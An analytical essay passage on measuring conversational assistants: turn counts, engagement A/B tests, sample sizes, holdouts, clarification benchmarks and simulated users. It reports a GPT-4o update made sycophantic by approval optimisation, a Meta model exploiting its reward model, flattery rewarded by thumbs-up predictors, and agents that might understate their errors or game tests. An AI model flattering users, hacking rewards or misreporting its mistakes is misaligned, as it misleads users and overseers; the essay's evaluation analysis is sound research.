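The same split works for an assistant, with conversations in place of sessions and turns in place of queries. A developer who counted all messages would reward an assistant for needing three attempts at every task. Turns per conversation is a better measure of efficiency but, as with Bing's queries, only when the user got what they wanted. Some developers already measure how often people return. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), for example, reports A/B tests that measured how many days a week people used an agent and their average number of sessions.

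However, return visits respond slowly. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment that deliberately gave worse rankings to about half of 2.2 million search engine users. Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days before starting to fall. The fall did not become statistically significant for almost two weeks, so a team running a one-week test could have approved the worse rankings.

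Some of these users kept searching but stopped trusting the engine with difficult questions. Among those who had seen clearly bad results, the share of simple queries, such as the name of a website they wanted to visit, rose by about a quarter. If users lost trust in an assistant in the same way, its average number of turns might well fall, because they would bring it only easy tasks.

### One log, three explanations

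Developers don't agree on whether longer conversations are good or bad. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's main measures were engagement breadth, the share of days on which people used the characters, and engagement depth, the total engagement of those who used them at all. Meta selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In seven-day A/B tests of new versions, the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

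These aims are nearly the opposite of the completion goal that OpenAI set out in August 2025. The difference is reasonable if people want company from one product and finished work from the other. But an assistant's purpose doesn't always determine whether longer use counts as success. *SkillChain* (2026) tested a shopping assistant and counted it as an improvement when users spent more time on its answers and when more of them clicked a product or asked a follow-up question. The team that builds assistants for older adults found that counting interactions could mislead, and it now looks more at the number of turns in a conversation. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* asks whether conversation itself is becoming the outcome that matters.

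Even for a task as simple as moving a meeting, a shorter conversation can mean that the assistant succeeded, that the user gave up, or that neither of them noticed an error. Suppose 100 users make the Friday request. The current version guesses, and 40 users have to correct it. The table compares this version with three possible new ones.

| Version | Right first time | Wrong, user corrects the assistant | Wrong, user fixes the calendar alone | Wrong, user doesn't notice | Average turns |
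|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Guesses better | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Replies so slowly that some users give up | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Confirms each change with only "Done" | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.2 |

All three new versions leave the same counts in the log: 80 conversations of one turn, 20 of two turns, and 20 corrections. A test with a million users would show that each one shortens conversations by 14% and halves corrections. It could not distinguish the real improvement from the other two without information from outside the conversation, such as whether the meeting moved again later. Cursor's A/B tests of Composer had a similar limitation, because fewer complaints could have meant better edits or fewer attempts at difficult ones.

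Return visits may not distinguish the versions either. A user who discovers on Friday afternoon that the assistant moved the wrong meeting will probably come back to sort it out, which looks like loyalty. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), who tested a conversational assistant at Meta, note in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that a return within six hours doesn't show whether the user came back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't.

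A/B tests can still reveal failures that other checks miss. The twelfth version of Meta's characters did unusually well in offline tests, where a reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. In the A/B test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

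### The GPT-4o update

When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it trusted a favourable A/B test over its own testers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

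In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision from *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests of HH's behaviour also looked good.

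The people who tried HH before the launch were less happy with it. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it calls a "vibe check", and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers had found the behaviour slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the question, and the company went ahead because the users who had tried the model liked it.

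The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them too much. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

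OpenAI then changed how it reviews new models. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to improve its A/B tests, which had lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

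OpenAI named ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as its measures, not turns to success. The episode is therefore good evidence that optimizing for approval can make an assistant sycophantic, but it isn't evidence that optimizing for short conversations can. If HH did too much to keep people talking, a penalty on turns might have counted against it.

Meta's experience suggests that thumbs-up ratings can also discourage clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues found that users often didn't rate an early clarifying reply but did rate the concrete answer that came later. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore scored wordy replies higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the models learned to score flattery highly too. Meta decided not to use these predictions directly as a reward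 in reinforcement learning.

HH's success with daily return is a problem for anyone who wants to use Bing's measure for chatbots. People mostly return to a search engine because it finds things, but they may return to a chatbot because it praises them. Return visits are therefore a reasonable measure for an assistant that reschedules meetings, but a risky one for an assistant that people confide in. OpenAI kept using the measure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company set a goal in an October 2025 internal memo of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

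The March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. If each release is slightly worse than the one before, every test result may look acceptable.

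### How many conversations a test needs

Whether a test can detect a change depends on how large the change is and how much the measure varies. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend at least that 80% for the main measure and the guardrails.

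| Change to detect | $\sigma^2$ | $\delta$ | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in an average of 4 turns, with a standard deviation of 4 | 16 | 0.08 | 40,000 |
| 10% rise in a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.6 million |

With 40,000 conversations in each group, a developer would probably detect a fall from 4 turns to 3.92. In the same test, the old version would cause about 40 cases of the harm and the new one about 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The harm would have to become well over 50% more common before the developer was likely to detect it. A test that is large enough for the main measure can therefore be 40 times too small for a guardrail. Real tests need even more conversations than the table shows, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

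A guardrail metric with too little data will nearly always appear unharmed. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's MSN website in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, a meaningful amount for that business, but the result was not statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, so the team could not conclude that nothing had changed. Detecting a 0.5% change would have taken more than 200 times as many users.

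A stated margin helps because the developer then has to show that any harm is smaller than the margin, rather than merely fail to find harm. For the margin on returned orders in *Selling in the Wild*, the rule gives about 25,000 orders per group. Developers can also count the behaviour that leads to harm, which is usually much more common than the harm. If an assistant acts without asking on 10% of the requests where it should have asked, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,600 such requests per group, although someone has to find and label them first.

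Sample size was probably not OpenAI's problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so the company could have collected 1.6 million conversations in each group very quickly. But it wasn't measuring sycophancy, and a larger test would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked HH.

Even large companies have limited time for A/B tests. Li and colleagues report that each result takes seven days and that a typical experiment can compare only a few of the versions a team would like to try. To predict results in advance, they first tried a score from a model trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. In eight later experiments, they got 72 clear predictions from that score about engagement over the following week. Only 24 were right, and 31 pointed in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the score with other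 information, such as whether the new model was in a higher capability tier than the old one, produced no predictions in the wrong direction. Meta uses the formula to choose which versions to test, but still relies on A/B tests and human review to decide what to launch. Li and colleagues also warn that "engagement is not user welfare".

Averages can hide opposite effects in different groups. In a Bing experiment meant to keep the number of ads steady, ads per page fell by 0.6% overall. They rose by 0.3% on the first page of results but fell by 2.3% on pages that people reached with the back button. Similarly, a new version of an assistant might ask fewer unnecessary questions about clear requests and fewer necessary ones about ambiguous requests, and both changes would appear as greater efficiency in the average.

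The developer can look at the two kinds of request separately, but has to sort them by something the new version can't affect, such as the user's opening message. Comparing only the conversations in which each version asked a question would be a mistake, because the new version changes which conversations those are. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a new ranking method at Bing that had no effect on how often people searched. Average searches per user still rose both among users who saw a certain kind of link and among those who didn't, because the method had moved some moderately active users from one group to the other.

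### Keeping some users on an old version

Both of Meta's accounts rely on results from a single week, which is too short to show some effects. Novelty can make a change look better than it is. When Microsoft's Edge browser prompted people to add a favourite site to their start page, clicks on those sites rose by 2.07% over four weeks, but almost all of the gain came from the visit in which the prompt appeared. A flattering assistant might also please people at first and annoy them later. Mistakes can take longer than a week to surface too, like the lapsed contract that the supplier mentions only at the next order.

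Running a test for longer helps detect delayed effects but doesn't always make the results more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user hardly shrank over a month, because the differences between light and heavy users grew over that time. A more precise result required more users from the start.

Another remedy is a long-running holdout, a small group of randomly chosen users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else gets each new release. The developer can then measure the releases' combined effect. Suppose each of ten releases makes the once-in-1,000 harm 2% more common. Detecting one of those increases would take about 40 million conversations per group. After ten releases the harm is 22% more common, and a comparison with the holdout needs only about 330,000 conversations per group. A holdout is well suited to detecting the gradual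 drift that Altman described, provided the developer measures the right outcome.

Nie and colleagues tested each version of Meta's characters against the one before. They report strong growth in engagement over nine months, but add that not all of it came from the new models. Here too, a holdout group that kept the first public version might have shown how much of the growth did.

The best evidence here for running long comparisons comes from search engines, not assistants. Song and colleagues needed almost two weeks to detect that worse rankings were driving people away. Kohavi and colleagues tracked users after a 47-day experiment and found that their behaviour took about three weeks to return to normal. In another case, people who had a very bad experience because of a bug were still using Bing less than before three months later. These lasting effects can distort the next experiment if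 the same users stay together in one group, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend randomly reassigning users for each experiment.

A holdout requires the company to keep an old model running, and the people who use it miss any improvements. That may be acceptable when the difference is a few turns, but a company that finds that its old version encourages delusions should move everyone off it, even if this ends the comparison.

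## Measures that separate necessary turns from wasted ones

A turn count does not distinguish necessary questions from pointless ones, and logs of real use rarely show which questions were necessary. In a test, though, the evaluator can fix the user's intention in advance and check whether each question helped the assistant find it.

### How RegretBench scores a conversation

RegretBench, from Ta and colleagues, starts each conversation with an ambiguous request, such as one for the main actors in *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. Each item lists the possible meanings and the details that tell them apart, such as the year. The benchmark picks one meaning at random and gives it to a simulated user, while the assistant sees only the request. The assistant can answer straight away or first ask up to five questions in its own words. A program tries to match each question to one of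 the listed details, and the simulated user replies based on the match. A question that matches none counts as unsupported and brings no information.

The reward for the whole conversation is

$$R = U - C - P$$

The success term $U$ is 1 if the assistant ends up with the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The term $C$ is a small deduction for every token the assistant writes. The penalties $P$ cover, among other things, unsupported questions, questions the assistant asks after the meaning is clear, and conversations that reach the limit without an answer.

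Regret is the reward of a reference policy minus the assistant's reward on the same item. The reference policy is a planner that works directly from the list of meanings and details, so it can calculate which question is most worth asking. Because asking helps more on some items than on others, Ta and colleagues also compute normalized regret, which divides regret by the amount the reference policy gains over the best immediate answer. Suppose that, for the Friday request, the reference policy earns 0.95, the best immediate answer 0.50 and the assistant 0.80. The assistant's regret is 0.15 and the possible gain is 0.45, so its normalized regret is 0.33. An assistant that matches the reference policy scores 0, one that only matches the best immediate answer scores 1, and one whose questions reduce its reward below that of the best immediate answer scores more than 1.

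The table shows results for factual questions with a cooperative simulated user. It counts only clarifying turns, not the final answer.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Clarifying turns | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
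| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

K2-V2 would rank first by turn count because it almost never asked clarifying questions, but it was wrong most of the time. Success rate alone doesn't distinguish GPT-4.1 from Llama 4 Scout, although Llama needed nearly one more clarifying turn per conversation. By this reward, Llama did hardly better than if it had answered at once.

The reward also has weaknesses, because it counts the tokens the assistant writes rather than measuring the user's effort. K2-Think V2 took 3.4 times as many clarifying turns as GPT-4.1, but its token penalty was 40 times as large, so its very low reward mostly reflects how much it wrote rather than how often it asked. The reward doesn't count what the user writes, so it favours short questions that need long answers, such as "What else should I know?" CollabLLM's reward avoids this by counting both the user's and the assistant's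 tokens.

The reward also gives every wrong answer the same score of zero, which is a mild penalty. When Ta and colleagues showed Qwen 3.5 Flash an example of a good clarifying dialogue, its clarifying turns fell from 1.07 to 0.95 and its success from 71.1% to 69.3%. Its reward still rose slightly, from 0.566 to 0.571, because using fewer tokens and incurring smaller penalties raised the reward more than the drop in success lowered it. If each wrong answer had lost half a point instead of scoring zero, the reward would have fallen. Fewer turns don't have to mean less success, however. A different prompt, which explained when to ask and when to answer, cut clarifying turns to 1.01 and raised success to 71.5%.

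An assistant could also learn to suit the matching program instead of the user. That second prompt advises against asking "Which person do you mean?" if the model could ask about something more specific, such as the person's occupation or era. Many people would probably find the general question easier to answer. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that the program may sometimes mark a useful question as unsupported.

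RegretBench includes only noticeably ambiguous requests and makes every meaning equally likely, so it can't measure how often an assistant asks for clarification when a request is already clear.

### Clear and ambiguous versions of the same request

Paired requests test whether an assistant asks only when it needs to. The user says "Move my Friday meeting to next week" once when she has two meetings that Friday and once when she has only one. An assistant that asks which meeting she means both times wastes a turn in the second case, and one that never asks has to guess in the first. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to clarify, reports that its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84.0% of vague and clear instructions combined. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially on the second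 figure.

Pairs can also show the effect of not asking a needed question. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents attempted the same simulated science tasks with full instructions and with corrupted ones, and could ask for the missing information. In 62 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with the full instructions and failed with the corrupted ones. It asked no questions in 59 of those failures.

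*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. It measures separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the full version. These are the results for three of the seven versions (six incomplete and one full), averaged over 20 combinations of model and agent software.

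| Instructions | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Leaving out the constraints would seem harmless if we measured only the completion rate. But the score of zero is harsh, because nobody had told the agents about the rules they broke. Many of these failures may not be over-compliance if we judge an assistant by what it knew when it acted.

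Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 48 pairs of cases that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see it. In one pair, the user wants an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can move a file to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The agent can respond by acting, asking for permission, asking for missing information, or refusing.

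Pochampally also showed how to game such a test. A three-line rule that mostly looks for risky words agreed with human annotators on 69.1% of all scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in the expected direction in 46% to 71%. An evaluator should therefore give credit only when the assistant gets both halves of a pair right.

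The test also has to let the assistant act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user 47.5% of the time when it judged a proposed action, but 4.2% of the time when it had to carry out the same tasks with tools. All ten models tested asked less when they were acting, though the two settings differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

### Labelling each turn

An evaluator who knows what the user wants can also label each turn as a needed question, a needless question, a repair or a justified objection, and count only the needless questions and repairs. For the Friday request, a corrected guess takes as many turns as a question, but only the guess adds to this count, because it needs a repair.

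ClarifyMT-Bench (Luo et al.) labels each point in a conversation "clarify" or "answer", which separates answering too early from asking for too long. The label depends on the kind of reply the simulated user just gave. The assistant should answer after a precise reply or a refusal to say more, and ask again after a vague, off-topic, contradictory or false reply. This rule is crude, because a reply like "Oh, the supplier thing, I guess" is vague but clear enough to act on.

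*ABISS* (2026), a test of systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries, has several models vote on whether each clarifying question is relevant. A manual check of 220 simulated replies found that the answers were almost always correct. Most of the labelling errors led the simulated user to withhold an answer it should have given. An assistant trained on such labels might learn not to ask good questions.

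People don't agree especially well on these labels either. Pochampally's three annotators had an agreement of 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the four possible responses.

Repair can be particularly hard to recognize. In Huang's study of how users react to being contradicted, a labelling model classed 21% of one simulator's replies to a challenge as repair because they had the form "I meant …". A second model checked 40 of these replies and classed 19 as insisting on the original request in other words. Labels like these could make an assistant that raised a justified objection appear to have misunderstood the user.

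A count of wasted turns would also reward an assistant for putting a needless question in the same reply as a needed one, so the evaluator should label each question separately. If the user doesn't notice a mistake, there will be no correction to count, so the evaluator still has to compare the final result with what the user wanted.

Good labels can make training more efficient. *Asking What Matters* trained a small model with a reward for asking questions that matter and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5 on underspecified programming tasks while asking 41% fewer questions.

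### Scoring respect for the user's choices

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help people stay in control of their decisions, using 500 test messages for each behaviour. Each reply starts with 10 points, and a language model deducts points for faults, such as 4 points for asking about something other than the most critical gap. Four of the behaviours relate to over-compliance.

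| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A question that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | A request to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Respecting unusual values | A choice in which the user puts an odd preference ahead of, say, money | 42.1% |

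The newest models in the test were much better at asking. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%, while twelve older models scored under 10%.

Separate scores are useful because pushback can be right in one case and wrong in another. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%) but lowest on respecting unusual values (25.1%). xAI's models scored highest on correcting misinformation and lowest on leaving important decisions to the user. A single score for willingness to disagree would have hidden these differences.

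In a check with 468 people, agreement between the model that judged the replies and the average human score was 0.58. Agreement between individual people and the average of the others was only 0.32, so the model's scores were no more erratic than theirs.

The test of clarifying questions would be easy to game because every message in it lacks crucial information. An assistant that asked good questions about every request, even clear ones, would lose no points for the unnecessary questions. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to try to maximize the scores, and note that experienced users may prefer a quick answer based on assumptions.

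### Three assistants and the price of an error

None of these tests shows how many questions are worth asking to avoid one mistake. Suppose three assistants each handle 100 requests. Half are clear, and half are as ambiguous as the Friday request, with a best guess that is right 60% of the time. One assistant always guesses, and another always asks. The third asks a question on 40 of the ambiguous requests and 5 of the clear ones. The table gives each assistant's total penalty, measured in questions, so lower is better.

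| Assistant | Questions | Wrong actions | Cost if an error equals 1 question | 4 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 400 |
| Asks selectively | 45 | 4 | 49 | 61 | 85 | 125 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each of the four weights given to an error produces a different ranking of the assistants. Guessing ranks best until an error counts as much as about 2.8 questions, asking selectively ranks best from there to about 13.8, and always asking ranks best beyond that. A turn count ranks the guessing assistant first whatever the weight. Even if users correct every mistake in one extra turn, the guessing assistant averages 1.2 turns per request, compared with about 1.5 for the selective assistant and 2 for the one that always asks.

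A single weight for all mistakes is still too crude when some are much worse than others. Suppose that 10 of the 50 ambiguous requests concern shared meetings, where a mistake is as bad as 20 questions, and the other 40 concern private reminders, where a mistake is as bad as one question. The average weight is 4.8. An assistant that asks only about the shared meetings asks 10 questions and gets 16 reminders wrong, for a total of 26. An assistant that asks about all 50 requests has a total of 50. But an evaluator who gave every mistake a weight of 4.8 would calculate a total of about 87 for the first assistant and prefer the second.

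*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, weights errors by what is at stake. A threat to life has a weight of 10, financial loss or fraud 5, failing a vulnerable customer 4, a breach of privacy or compliance 2, and poor service 1. The test also reports how often an assistant takes protective action on a call that doesn't need it. Without that figure, an assistant could lower its risk score by treating every call as an emergency. The weights are debatable, because they make ten cases of poor service as bad as one threat to life, and most people would surely set that ratio far higher.

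Another option is to grade errors after they happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has a language model read the record of an agent's actions and grade the severity of each error from 0 to 10. This can cover mistakes that nobody foresaw, but an agent that described its mistakes mildly might get lower severity grades. The judge should therefore check the agent's actions and their effects, not just its account of them.

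### Waiting for the consequences

Outside a test, the evaluator doesn't know what the user intended, but later events can reveal it. If a customer reopens a support ticket, a developer reverts a change or a user moves a meeting again within a week, the first result was probably wrong. Counting these mistakes removes some of the advantage an assistant gains by guessing when its errors go unnoticed until after the conversation ends.

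Delayed outcomes can mislead too. Someone may move a meeting again because a colleague is ill, and a customer who has given up won't reopen a ticket. A company could improve its figures by making tickets hard to reopen or by logging repeat complaints as new tickets. An assistant trained on this signal might also avoid work that users are likely to undo, as Composer did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits. The developer should track how many tasks the assistant completes and ask a random sample of users, some days later, whether the result was what they wanted. Holdout groups can catch harm that takes longer to appear.

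### How far to trust simulated users

Many of these tests depend on simulated users, and some simulators resemble people quite well. *SimulatorArena* (2025) covers 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to chance.

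But a simulated user can sound real and still make a task too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers often gave a full name, email address and order number at the start, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. An agent that fails to ask for missing details will therefore look better with simulated customers than with real ones.

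The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They judged that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as passes had failed or only partly succeeded. The disagreement is too large to ignore, although the participants may have been wrong about some of them, since a customer can't see a mistake in the airline's database.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the user simulator moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks between 67% and 76%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. The agent did worse with simulators than with American participants on the hardest tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. It succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English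 (50.6%), and the simulators also predicted its results less accurately for the first group.

In a sample of failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues also attributed more of the failures to the user when the user was a person (62%) than when it was a simulator (40%). Real users seem to make more of the omissions and mistakes that an assistant could catch by asking a good question.

Simulated users are also too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A simulator wrote the customer's next message at several points in a sample of these conversations. It behaved much like the customers who eventually paid. When it stood in for customers who didn't pay, it showed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real customers. Telling the simulator that it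 could lose interest barely helped, because it then also became less interested when standing in for customers who paid.

Clarifying questions stop being worthwhile if they drive too many users away, so a user simulator that never leaves can't show whether an assistant has reached that point.

A simulated user may also have more information than a real user would. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of clarification in software projects, gives its simulated user a detailed requirements document to answer from. Real people sometimes answer wrongly, as the participants in the Amazon product study did.

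These faults can favour either kind of assistant. A simulated user who volunteers every detail makes questions look unnecessary, while one who always knows the answer and never leaves makes them look more useful than they are. Prompting doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings about real customers, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

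Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. RegretBench, whose simulated user runs on GPT-5 Nano, has not yet been checked this way. Its ranking is therefore provisional, particularly where models differ as little as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do.
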